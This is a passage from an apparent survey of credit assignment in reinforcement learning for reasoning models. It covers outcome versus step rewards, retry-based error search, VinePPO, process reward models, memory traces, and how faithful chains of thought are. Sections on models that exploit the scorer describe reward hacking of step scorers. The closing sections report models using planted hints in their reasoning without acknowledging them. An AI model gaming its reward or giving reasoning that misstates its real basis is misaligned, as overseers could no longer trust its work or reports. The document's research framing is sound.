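Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, make the most general case for outcome rewards. They compare process supervision, where the learner gets a reward for every step, with outcome supervision, where it gets only the total. They prove that if the data have good coverage, outcome supervision needs more data than process supervision only by a factor polynomial in the number of steps. Many researchers had assumed the gap was much larger for long chains.

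The idea resembles working out prices from receipts that show only totals. If bread and milk cost 5 euros, milk and cheese cost 6, and bread and cheese cost 7, then bread costs 3, milk 2 and cheese 4. The procedure in the paper is:

1. Split a set of recorded attempts in half.
2. Using one half, find a function that gives every step a reward, such that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible.
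3. Use this function to label every step in the other half.
4. Train on the labelled half with any method that uses step rewards.

Leaving aside constants and a logarithmic term, the error in the estimated value of a new policy is at most about

√(H³C / N)

where H is the number of steps, N is the number of recorded attempts and C measures coverage. To find C, compare how often the new policy would take each action in each situation with how often the data contain that action in that situation, and take the largest ratio. Doubling the number of steps, with C unchanged, requires eight times as many attempts for the same guarantee.

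Coverage of individual steps is a much weaker requirement than coverage of whole attempts. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, earlier choices don't affect the situation at later steps, and the choices in the recorded attempts were random. Each option appears in half the attempts, so C is 2, while each sequence of ten options appears in one attempt in 1,024. Earlier analyses of outcome data often relied on coverage of whole attempts, and the main technical contribution of Jia and colleagues is a proof that coverage of individual steps is enough.

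Inferred step rewards could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The reward for one step might be too high by 1 and the reward for another too low by 1, and the total would still match. If different attempts pass through the same situation, however, the data combine different beginnings with different endings. An error in a beginning that cancels with one ending will usually not cancel with another, so the totals won't match. An error that cancels in every combination does no harm, because it doesn't change the total for any attempt.

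The theorem is about how much information a large set of totals contains, and it doesn't show that blaming every step equally uses that information well. The procedure works out a separate reward for each step before training begins, which GRPO never does. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap in practice between the two kinds of supervision probably comes from the algorithms. The theorem also doesn't help explain a single failure, because one total doesn't reveal the reward for each step.

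### Where the assumptions fail

The main result rests on these assumptions:

- The learner works from a fixed set of independent attempts, all from the same source.
- The outcome is the sum of the step rewards.
- The set of reward functions that the learner considers includes the true one.
- The current state contains everything about the past that matters for what happens next.
- The data cover the actions that a new policy would take.

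A written chain can easily violate the assumption that the outcome is a sum over steps. In the ten-step example, the outcome is the product of the step results, so a single 0 makes it 0. Putting the entire reward on the last step would make it a sum, but then the last state would have to include whether all the earlier steps were right. The data would cover that state well only if whole chains often succeeded. About 60% of chains succeed when each step is right 95% of the time, but only one in 1,024 does when each step is right half the time.

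Coverage is a problem for language models even when the outcome is a sum. Researchers usually define the state as all the text so far. Two attempts that differ in their third word never share a state again, so the beginning of one can't be combined with the ending of the other. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, in this setting, coverage of steps essentially reduces to coverage of whole attempts. Their result is more useful in areas such as robotics, where different movements can lead to the same position. A language model may still recognise the same mistake in two different texts, but this measure of coverage doesn't reflect that. Ren and Xie note that researchers could use a looser measure that accounts for the learner's ability to generalise.

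When the outcome really is a sum, the H⁴ growth that Ren and Xie found compares with H³ for step rewards, so seeing only totals costs one extra factor of H. They prove that no method can avoid this. Their exponential result for chains in which every step must succeed holds even with C at most 2. The expected shortfall from the best policy can then be at least

¼ × (1 − N / 2ᴴ⁻¹)

To bring this bound below 1/8, the learner needs more than 256 attempts for 10 steps, 262,144 for 20 steps and 268 million for 30. Good coverage of the individual steps doesn't help, because only the rare attempts in which everything goes right are informative.

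Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that choose their own attempts instead of using a fixed record. Under a related condition on coverage, one of their methods needs a number of attempts that grows only polynomially with the number of steps. The method has to estimate the step rewards and the value of future states together, because a learner that estimates the rewards first can get stuck repeating attempts that never correct its mistaken estimates. Chen and colleagues also showed that missing step rewards can matter even in a short chain. They constructed a two-step problem in which the learner already knows how its actions affect the state. The number of attempts needed grows as the square of the number of unknown quantities in the reward if the learner sees step rewards, but exponentially if it sees only the total.

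A thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), compares the two kinds of supervision for training a verifier, a model that judges whether a solution is correct. It derives that the advantage of step labels grows as n / ln n for a chain of n steps, if the steps aren't redundant. In an experiment with 20-step chains, step labels reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of 6.7. This reduction is substantial but far from exponential, and the thesis describes it as compatible with the theorem by Jia and colleagues.

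Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu found an experimental counterpart to the exponential cases. On problems where their base model had almost no chance of producing the right sequence, training on final rewards left that chance at zero, while training with a check after every token raised it.

### Learning from a mixture of easy and hard problems

Short chains succeed more often and leave less uncertainty about which step failed. When a two-step chain with the same 95% per-step reliability fails, each step has a 51% chance of being wrong, compared with 12.5% in the ten-step chain.

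Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied a task in which the prompt lists the links of two separate chains of points and names a starting point. The model has to name the end of the chain containing that point. It can write intermediate points first, but only the final answer is rewarded. A model that wanders back and forth along the correct chain before reaching the end earns the same reward as one that goes straight there. Even so, Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a simple transformer learns to follow the links directly, one after another, if enough of the training problems start near the end of a chain. It can then solve longer problems than it saw in training. Without these easier problems, the model's behaviour barely changes even after an exponentially long time.

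Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, found that the range of difficulties matters too. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a check of the final answer. Their model can already carry out each operation but has to learn which one to apply at each step. Beyond a critical chain length, the gradient from final rewards is exponentially small at the start of training, but a model given the correct intermediate states can still learn.

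When the training data mix many lengths, the model learns the short chains first, which lets it occasionally succeed on slightly longer ones. Progress is steady if each length is only moderately greater than the one before, but large gaps produce long plateaus followed by sudden jumps. Huang and colleagues saw the same patterns when they trained models to multiply, using different mixtures of digit lengths.

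Patel and colleagues' best schedule also began with short episodes, but someone had to choose when to lengthen them. A smooth mixture of lengths produces a similar progression without a schedule. If practice on short chains raises the reliability of each step from 50% to 90%, the success rate on ten-step chains rises from 0.1% to 35%. Most groups of eight attempts will then contain both successes and failures.

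## Finding the faulty step by retrying and by scoring steps

When a written chain of reasoning fails, a learner that has saved its steps can retry from a step in the middle. Each retry gets its own final reward, and a few of these rewards can show where the error is.

In the earlier ten-step chain, each step is right 95% of the time and the learner cannot recover from an error. After a failure, the learner keeps steps 1 to 5 and generates new versions of steps 6 to 10. Researchers call this return to a saved prefix a reset. The new attempt succeeds with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, if the first five steps are right, and always fails if any of them is wrong.

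A single successful retry therefore shows that the first half contains no error. A failed retry is weaker evidence, but three retries from an error-free first half would all fail only 1.2% of the time (0.226³). Three failed retries raise the chance that the first half contains an error from 56% to 99%.

The learner then repeats the test on the half that contains the error. If step 7 was the wrong one, the search could go like this:

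| Restart after step | Result | Possible faulty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | First retry succeeds | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| 7 | Three retries fail | 6, 7 |
| 6 | One retry fails, the next succeeds | 7 |

This took six retries and 22 newly written steps, or about as much text as two full chains. At worst it would take 12 retries (four tests of three each), while testing all nine prefixes could take 27. Doubling the chain's length adds only one test.

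Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, used this halving search to label steps in solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems. They generated eight continuations per test and stopped searching when the remaining piece was shorter than about a sixteenth of an average solution. Their method produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from testing every step with the same computing budget. Part of that gain came from saving the continuations and also searching the failed ones for errors.

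### When the search goes wrong

The search depends on a clean prefix usually leading to success. If the steps are less reliable, a clean first half often fails three times by chance:

| Reliability of each step | Chance that a clean first half fails three times | Retries needed to reduce this to about 1.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.2% | 3 |
| 90% | 6.9% | 5 |
| 70% | 58% | 24 |
| 50% | 91% | 140 |

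A worse problem arises when the model can't do one of the steps. Suppose step 7 requires a fact the model doesn't know. Retries from every earlier point also fail, so the search keeps moving towards the start and eventually marks step 1 as the error, even though it was correct. Luo and colleagues left out questions that were too hard or too easy for the model, to reduce mislabelling.

A failed chain can also have more than one wrong step, as about one in five do in the 95% example. The search finds only the first wrong step, because every longer prefix includes it. That is enough for a retry, which replaces everything from that step on, but not for labeling every mistake.

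Later steps may also repair an earlier error, so one successful retry doesn't prove that the steps it continued from were correct. If retries from a faulty first half reach the right answer 20% of the time, there is a 49% chance that at least one of three will do so, making the first half look correct.

It is unclear how common such repairs are. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that a reasoning model's reflection after it proposes an answer mostly confirms that answer and rarely corrects it. This finding doesn't cover repairs made before the first answer. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) describes self-correction as common in long chains, so it labels a step wrong if it builds on an earlier error and right if it corrects the error or starts a new, error-free approach.

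### The value of each prefix

A learner can deal with repairs by counting successes instead of looking for a single one. To estimate the value of a prefix (the probability of reaching a correct answer from there), the learner generates K continuations and takes the share that succeed, which is called a Monte Carlo estimate because it relies on random samples. The credit for a step is the change in value across it:

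credit = value after the step − value before the step

If step 7 of the ten-step chain is wrong, the value starts at 0.60, rises to 0.81 after step 6 and then falls to 0. Each of the first six steps gets a credit of 0.03 or 0.04, step 7 gets −0.81, and the last three get 0 because the chain has already failed. With these values, the learner can estimate the credit for each step of a single chain, whereas with final rewards alone, a correct step's credit of about +0.03 emerged only as an average over hundreds of attempts.

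With nine continuations, the typical error of an estimated value can be as large as 0.17, so a drop of 0.81 is easy to detect but a rise of 0.04 is far too small to measure. If the model recovers from the mistake a fifth of the time, the value falls to 0.2 instead of 0, which is still a clear drop.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, built a training method on these estimates. They started from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy gradient method that normally trains a second network, called a value network or critic, to predict the value of each prefix. VinePPO drops that network and does the following:

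1. Generate a solution and split it into steps.
2. Return to the start of each step and generate nine continuations from there.
3. Use the share that reach the correct answer as the value of that prefix.
4. Give every token in a step the change in value across the step.

The extra continuations are used only to estimate values, and the model doesn't train on them directly. In one example, a model took five steps to solve an algebra problem with complex numbers. Its chance of success was 0.4 both at the start and after the first step. The second step, which multiplied out the brackets correctly, raised it to 1.0 and received all the credit. Most steps in the solutions that Kazemnejad and colleagues examined changed the chance of success little or not at all.

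They tested two models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. These are the shares of test problems solved:

| Model and test | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 44.6% | 50.1% | 53.4% |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 17.8% | 18.1% | 23.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 74.8% | 78.9% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 36.4% | 42.8% | 46.0% |

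PPO and VinePPO differed only in how they estimated values, so the gap between the last two columns shows the effect of better credit assignment. Using more continuations per prefix also improved results. The smaller model reached 19.9% on MATH with one continuation, 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine.

### What retrying costs

Generating all those continuations made each training iteration up to five times slower than PPO for the smaller model and up to twice as slow for the larger one. But with VinePPO, the smaller model matched PPO's best accuracy in 9 times fewer training steps and a third of the time, and the larger model did so in 2.8 times fewer steps and two-thirds of the time.

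The compute needed rises steeply with the length of the chain. Splitting a 23,000-token chain into 100 segments and generating nine continuations from each boundary produces about 450 times as much text as the original chain, since each continuation covers half the chain on average. A binary search with nine continuations per test needs at most 63 continuations, but it finds only the first error and gives no credit to the other steps.

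In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) score each segment of reasoning without generating new text. After each segment, they measure the probability the model assigns to a known correct answer and a reference solution, and credit the segment with the rise or fall. The method ignores valid solutions that don't resemble the reference. Ielanskyi and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates could even be nonsensical when a problem has several very different solutions.

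A value network takes little compute to run once trained, but Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO's value networks were poor at judging steps. For most of training, the networks did little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps, even though they looked well trained by a standard measure. Their errors also grew as the solution went on. The researchers suspect that the networks relied on memorising the openings of solutions, which vary less than later steps.

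More recent results with critics are better. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a more expressive critic and found that this critic's lead over methods without one kept growing, while the lead of an earlier type of critic faded. In experiments with 4-billion-parameter models, *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) traced the instability of critics to the way developers update them, not to the networks themselves. Its critic could judge unfinished attempts about as accurately as finished ones. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) uses the critic's values to update the model partway through an attempt, before the final answer.

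*S3AC* (2026) compared a 35-billion-parameter critic with Monte Carlo estimates and found that the critic's predictions tracked how hard each problem was for the model. In one solution, the critic's value rose when the model found the candidate values and again when it worked out the requested term. Retrying is still useful for checking such critics. *TPPO* (2026) shows that if the critic's value rises between two points while the Monte Carlo value falls, the critic's advantages rank those points in the wrong order.

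VinePPO's finding therefore applies to the value networks of its time and isn't a general limit on learned ones.

### A drop in value and a wrong step

Like a gradient, a change in value measures a step's influence, which isn't always the same as fault. A correct step can lower the value if it leads to a calculation the model does badly, and a wrong step may barely lower it if the model usually notices and fixes the mistake. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore treats the correctness of the steps so far and the chance of eventual success as different quantities.

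This matters when researchers use Monte Carlo values as labels. *SCAN* (2025) attributes most mislabelled steps to the limits of the model that writes the continuations. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also has a language model read the continuation and check whether it fixes a mistake made in the step being scored. If it does, the step is labelled wrong even though the final answer was right.

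Another common mistake is to blame the step where a failure becomes visible instead of the one where it began. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) describes a program-verification agent that repeatedly called the same repair module until it ran out of time. An earlier decision had sent the task down an unsuitable repair path, which made the module look broken. Changing that decision led to a successful verification. In 12 of 25 failed runs, tracing the causes moved the blame to an earlier step.

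Resetting the run to different points can separate the routing decision from the loop that follows it. Retries that start inside the loop would keep failing, while a retry from before the routing decision could succeed. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) uses the same test in its instructions to a language model that reads failed runs. The instructions define the critical error as the one without which the run could have succeeded, and the model must not choose a later step merely because the failure is more visible there.

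Finding the faulty step by reading alone is difficult. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) contains 1,140 long failed runs in which people marked the earliest decisive error. The best of five existing methods identified the exact step in 13.2% of runs, and a new method that first summarises the run and retrieves likely steps did so in 24.1%.

Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, found that language models tend to settle on a plausible cause before they have read enough of a long record. They tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 50 failures with a median length of 286,000 tokens. Prompting it three more times to look for evidence it hadn't examined raised its score for naming the root cause from 0.471 to 0.608 (out of 1). Asking it to reconsider raised the score only to 0.479. For GPT-5.5, both prompts worked equally well. On short records, where there was little left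 to read, the extra prompts often made the model abandon a correct diagnosis.

In *Breaking Failure Cascades*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied how errors spread in models that answer questions about medical images. When the first invalid step came earlier, the final answer was more likely to be wrong, and a larger share of the later steps were also invalid. The researchers changed GRPO so that, in a failed attempt, it penalizes an invalid first step about 2.7 times as much as an invalid last step and reinforces valid steps.

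Early failures fell from 58.6% to 13.4%, and one model's average accuracy on five new tests rose from 26.7% to 30.7%. The same language model judged the steps in the initial analysis and during training, so some of the fall in early failures may come from learning what that judge accepts. The gain in accuracy is harder to explain that way.

### Models that score steps

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution. It can mark a suspect step in one pass, without retries, but the labels needed to train it are hard to get.

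Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 machine-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. For most of the project, the labellers stopped at the first wrong step. Such labels add information to a check of the final answer only when the solution is incorrect, by showing where the error is.

Lightman and colleagues tested the scorer by having it pick, from many solutions to each problem, the one with the highest product of step scores. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH. It did so for 72.9% of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on final answers and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer.

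The two scorers had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, using their large scorer to label the same solutions either step by step or as a whole. The step labels gave better results at every amount of data, which they attributed to easier credit assignment. Earlier work by Uesato and colleagues on school mathematics had found little difference in final accuracy, but Lightman and colleagues think that study used too little step-level data to show a difference. Their own study tested only how well each scorer selected finished solutions and didn't use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions.

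Human labels are expensive, and Monte Carlo values became the main substitute. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared the two. The scorer trained on human labels was the best at finding wrong steps, even though it had the least training data. The scorer trained on Monte Carlo labels had the most data and was the worst at this task, but it was the best at choosing among eight solutions, where the human-label scorer was the worst. This fits the difference between correctness and value, since Monte Carlo labels teach a scorer to predict success.

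Using a scorer to choose among solutions can bring only a small practical gain. With Luo and colleagues' scorer, a version of Gemini Pro went from 51% to 69.4% on the 500 MATH problems. But a simple majority vote over 64 solutions already reached 67.2%, so the scorer itself added about two points.

### Learning step scores from final answers

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, train a scorer without human step labels or extra continuations. They start from the principle that a solution is correct only if every step is correct. The scorer gives each prefix a probability pₜ that it already contains an error. A formula then combines these into one probability that the whole solution is wrong:

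P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, where wₜ = e^(pₜ/α) / (e^(p₁/α) + e^(p₂/α) + …)

Prefixes with higher error scores get more weight, and a smaller constant α strengthens this effect. For example, prefix scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 point to an error at step 3. Their plain average is 0.5, but the formula gives 0.65 with α = 1 and 0.89 with α = 0.2, close to the maximum of 0.9. Training adjusts the scorer until P matches whether the final answer was wrong.

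The scorer can learn where errors are because correct steps appear in both successful and failed solutions, while wrong steps rarely appear in successful ones. If it starts giving a correct type of step low scores, training on successful solutions raises them again. Wrong steps get little such correction, so their scores stay low.

Using the maximum itself, which seems simpler, failed. The last prefix contains the final answer, so the scorer learned to score that prefix and gave all the earlier ones a meaningless score. The formula prevents this by giving every prefix some weight.

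Jia, Fang and colleagues tested the scorer on ProcessBench, where it must recognise correct solutions and name the first wrong step in incorrect ones. These are the average scores out of 100 for 7-billion-parameter scorers:

| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo values at every step | 27.8 |
| Luo and colleagues' halving search | 30.8 |
| Best earlier method (PQM) | 38.1 |
| Weakest link | 40.2 |

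At this size, other methods beat the weakest-link scorer on the two hardest of the four problem sets. It also does worse than scorers trained on human step labels, though part of that gap may come from the data. When Jia, Fang and colleagues took human-labelled solutions and kept only a label for whether each solution contained an error, their method nearly matched a scorer trained on every step label.

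The principle fails when a model reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning, because the training data then include a faulty chain labeled as correct. The weakest-link formula, unlike the earlier theorem about inferring step rewards from totals, fits cases where one error makes the whole chain fail. It still needs enough successful chains in the data to show which steps are harmless.

### Models that exploit the scorer

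A scorer that sometimes makes errors can still help choose among finished solutions. Training on its scores is riskier, because the model learns to produce whatever scores well, including faulty steps that the scorer wrongly rates highly.

*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing model whose step scores kept rising late in training while its results got worse, because it kept gathering evidence and often stopped before producing a final edit. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports on web agents that were rewarded for individual steps and kept filling in form fields without ever submitting the form.

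One remedy is to use step scores only early in training. In the video-editing experiments, reducing the weight of these scores to zero between updates 20 and 30 stopped the decline. Across three types of task, the final result was 0.568, only slightly above the 0.559 from training on outcomes alone.

Another remedy is to reward good steps only when the whole attempt succeeds. But a model that always fails early in training would then get no reward, so *What Broke & Why* recommends giving some rewards, such as those for verified progress, even after failures.

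*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a reliable check of the final answer to determine when to train on step scores. If a group of attempts contains both successes and failures, training is ordinary GRPO. If every attempt fails, GRPO has no signal, so training uses the step scores instead. Each step then gets the sum of the scores from that step to the end, minus the group's average and divided by its standard deviation.

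This situation was common. For their 1.5-billion-parameter model, 46% of MATH problems produced only failures at the start and 40% still did after one pass through the data. The table shows that model's average accuracy on six mathematics tests:

| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answers only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores, always | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when all attempts fail | 26.7% |
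| Separate step scores, always | 21.7% |
| Separate step scores, only when all attempts fail (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Without the gate, both ways of using step scores did worse than using final answers alone, but with it they did better. The margin is modest, and a variant of GRPO without step scores reached 26.6%. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 42.0% to 43.6%. Agrawal and colleagues report larger gains, of about 20% and 12%, because they average the relative improvement on each test.

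They also checked whether the models were exploiting the scorer by having a second scorer rate solutions to very hard problems. A model trained on the product of step scores got 0.51 from the scorer used in its training but only 0.03 from the second. VeriGate got 0.20 and 0.14 respectively, which suggests that its gains depended less on one scorer's quirks. Both models answered fewer than 2% of these problems correctly.

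VeriGate's sums could be a problem. If every step in a ten-step attempt scores 0.5, the first step gets a total of 5 and the last gets 0.5, although neither step is better. Longer attempts also have larger totals. Adjusting for the group's average doesn't remove these differences, so the method could still reward extra steps.

### From the faulty step to a better one

Knowing which step was wrong doesn't reveal the correct one. In the A-B-C plan, a planner who knows that B's step failed still has four alternatives to try. When training makes a wrong line less likely, the probability moves to other lines the model might have written, which may also be wrong.

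Retrying has an advantage over scoring because it can find the error and a replacement at the same time. In the search that traced the error to step 7, the successful retry after step 6 must have contained a correct version of step 7. Scoring can only show where to restart. In the example, a retry that keeps the first six steps succeeds 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a new attempt from the beginning. The restart point can also be random or chosen by the model.

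None of this helps much if the model almost never gets the step right. If it wrote a correct step 7 once in a thousand tries, it would need nearly 1,200 retries on average to complete the chain, even if all the earlier steps were correct. The correct step would then have to come from somewhere else, such as a person, a stronger model or a reference solution.

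## What has to be remembered, and whether the record can be trusted

A learner can re-examine step 6 only if it still has a record of it when it learns that the attempt failed. Some records contain too little for any later examination to find the fault. A written chain of reasoning keeps every step, but the steps may not match the computation that produced the answer.

### Eligibility traces

The smallest useful record is an eligibility trace, a fading mark on each connection that recently took part in a decision. When a reward arrives, every connection changes in proportion to what is left of its mark:

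trace now = decay × previous trace + latest contribution

change in weight = rate × (r − b) × trace

In Williams's REINFORCE rule, the latest contribution is (y − p) × input.

Suppose the decay is 0.8 and an attempt has eleven steps. Each step uses a different connection and leaves a mark of 1. The attempt then fails, and these are the remaining marks:

| Steps back from the last one | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
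|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the mark left | 100% | 80% | 64% | 33% | 11% |

A step ten steps before the last one keeps 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of its original weight, whether or not it was faulty. If it was the only faulty step, it gets about 2% of the total blame, while the last three steps, which were correct, get 53%.

A slower decay doesn't solve this. With a decay factor of 0.98, the faulty step keeps 82% of its mark, but every later step keeps at least as much, so the blame is spread almost evenly. With a factor of 1, as in Williams's multi-step rule, it is spread exactly evenly. The trace also doesn't record when a connection was active, so a mark of 0.64 could come from full use two steps ago or from weaker use more recently.

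A trace takes one number per connection, however long the attempt lasts, and that number is stored at the connection that has to change. This makes traces attractive as a model of the brain, where a reward signal could reach many synapses at once and change the recently active ones. Bredenberg and Savin describe growing experimental support for synaptic changes that depend on both activity and reward, but say that much work remains.

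### Replay and recall

Episodic memory stores particular events, so a learner can replay a sequence of them after the result is known. For example, a learner might store a successful ten-step attempt and, during replay, set the value of each step equal to the value of the next one. Replaying the attempt from start to finish moves the value back only one step per pass, so the reward takes ten passes to affect the first step, whereas replaying it backwards takes one. Replay can therefore pass credit back through many steps without reducing it, but in this simple form every step gets the same amount.

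Recall can be more selective. Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, built an agent whose recall of an earlier moment determines where the credit goes. Their method, Temporal Value Transport, has four steps:

1. At every time step, the agent stores a compressed summary of its situation in a new row of its memory.
2. Later, it searches the memory for rows that help it choose actions and predict rewards. Each row gets a weight according to how well it matches the search.
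3. If the search is strong enough, the algorithm takes the reward the agent now expects and adds a share of it to the reward for each remembered moment, in proportion to that moment's weight.
4. The agent then learns as if it had received this extra reward at the earlier moment.

For example, suppose the agent expects a reward of 10 and its search gives one earlier moment a weight of 0.7. With a scaling constant of 0.9, that moment gets an extra reward of 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3. It gets the same amount whether it happened 30 seconds ago or 60. (The algorithm skips very recent moments, which ordinary learning can handle.)

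In the main test, the agent first explored two rooms, one of which contained a coloured square. Looking at the square earned nothing. The agent then spent 30 seconds collecting apples worth five points each, and finally had to pick the matching square from four. To learn the task, it had to connect the final reward with having looked for the square before the apples appeared.

Most reinforcement learning methods discount later rewards, which has much the same effect as a fading trace. At 15 steps per second, a reward 30 seconds away is 450 steps away. A discount of 0.96 per step shrinks it to about a hundred-millionth of its size. A discount of 0.998 leaves about 41%, but random variation in the apple rewards then obscures it. Of the agents compared, only the one with Temporal Value Transport learned to look for the square. It did so reliably, and also learned the task when the apple phase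 lasted 60 seconds.

In another task, the agent had to pick up a key before the apple phase and use it to open a door afterwards. An ordinary agent without discounting could learn this as long as the apple rewards varied little, so the main obstacle was noise from those rewards rather than the delay. Temporal Value Transport reduced the variance of the learning signal in the first phase by almost a factor of 100.

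The method still depends on early luck. The agent first picked up the key by chance in a few attempts, then learned that remembering the key helped it predict the reward behind the door. Credit flowed back to picking up the key only after that. The agent also learns to recall whatever helps predict the reward, which may not be what caused it. If it always passed a red lamp on the way to the key, remembering the lamp could help it predict the reward just as well, and the lamp would get credit.

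Hung and colleagues acknowledge that spurious recalls can assign value to the wrong moments. On most ordinary tasks without long delays, the agent did about as well with their method as without it, but it did slightly worse on one. They also compare their method with RUDDER, a method from the same period that has no separate memory search. RUDDER trains a network to predict the total reward and divides that reward among the steps according to how much each one affects the prediction.

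The three kinds of record compare as follows:

| Record | What it stores | How long it lasts | What it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility trace | One number per connection | Fades at a fixed rate | Changing recently used connections |
| Episodic memory | A summary of each moment | Until someone deletes it | Replaying a sequence, or selecting one moment however long ago it happened |
| Written chain of thought | The text of each step | Until someone deletes it | Reading, checking or changing a step, or restarting from it |

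Backpropagation also stores every unit's activity, but needs it only until the weights change. A written chain is the only one of the three that a person can read directly, but it records what the model wrote at each step, not how the model arrived at it.

### People who invent reasons

People's accounts of their own actions can be wrong in the same way. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the two halves of the brain. In an experiment by Gazzaniga and LeDoux, a split-brain patient saw a chicken claw with the half of his brain that controls speech and a snowy scene with the other half. His left hand, which is controlled by the half that saw the snow, chose a picture of a shovel. When they asked him why, he said you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Psychologists call this confabulation, giving an invented explanation without intending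 to deceive.

*A Higher Order Syntactic Thought (HOST) Theory of Consciousness* (Rolls, 2004) describes similar behaviour after damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that helps evaluate rewards. These patients may keep responding to a picture that no longer earns a reward, even while saying they shouldn't. They may also give a reason unrelated to what triggered the action. Rolls suggests that healthy people sometimes give such reasons too, when an action begins outside the brain's language system and that system then makes up a coherent account of it.

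Research on healthy people supports this. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 finding that people often confabulate explanations of their own behaviour. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) cites research that found people can fail to notice when an experimenter swaps the option they chose for another.

In all these cases, the explanation came after the action. A plan someone worked out in words beforehand is a different kind of record, because it could have guided the action. Written chains of thought also come before the answer, but the answer doesn't necessarily depend on them.

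### Steps that come after the answer is settled

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which reordering multiple-choice options reduced models' accuracy by up to 36%. The models never mentioned the order in their explanations, which justified whatever answer they had chosen. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports other tests in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning chains.

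*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured when a model settles on its answer in three ways. The researchers trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the model's final multiple-choice answer from its hidden states partway through a chain of reasoning. They also cut chains short and made the model answer immediately. And they had another language model read the same partial text and identify which answer, if any, the chain had reached.

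On MMLU-Redux, a test that mostly requires recalling facts, the first two methods could predict the final answer early in the chain, well before the reader. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with much lower accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1, they then improved at almost the same rate, so the written reasoning on these harder questions seems to have tracked the model's internal progress. The contrast between the two tests was weaker for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI.

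Even on easy questions, part of the chain reflected the model's actual reasoning. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe also found a large change in the model's leading answer.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked only at reasoning chains that had improved the model's output. They cut each chain after every sentence and asked the model for an answer. Confidence in the final answer typically jumped at a single sentence, often long before the end. Gemma 4 reached this point after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS after 43–68%.

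The researchers then altered some of the numbers in GPT-OSS's chains for competition mathematics problems. These are the shares of runs that kept the original answer:

| Numbers altered | Text up to the jump | Text after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text up to the jump clearly mattered more, though the comparison isn't quite even. When Scalena and colleagues altered numbers in the earlier text, they also removed everything after the jump, so the model had no chance to notice and repair the changes. The later text also had some influence, since altering half its numbers changed 28% of the answers.

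Monte Carlo estimates can also show which steps matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) generated 50 continuations from each step of a model's solutions to math problems. They counted a step as consequential if they were confident that it changed the chance of reaching the original final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps met this standard for a small Qwen model with its longer reasoning mode switched off.

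It can be hard to tell by reading a solution which steps affect the outcome. In one geometry solution, the model twice wondered whether it had made an error. The first time, this had no effect on its chance of reaching the correct answer. The second time, it led the model to find a sign error in the position of a point, which raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

Language models, even the largest, did poorly at rating the importance of each step from the text. Du and colleagues then trained models for this task. In solutions with wrong answers, 55–60% of the steps that the better models ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, compared with only 8–16% in solutions with correct answers. This is encouraging for finding faults, since failed attempts are the ones that need a diagnosis. But part of the difference may arise because the consequential step in a failed attempt is often just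 the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot.

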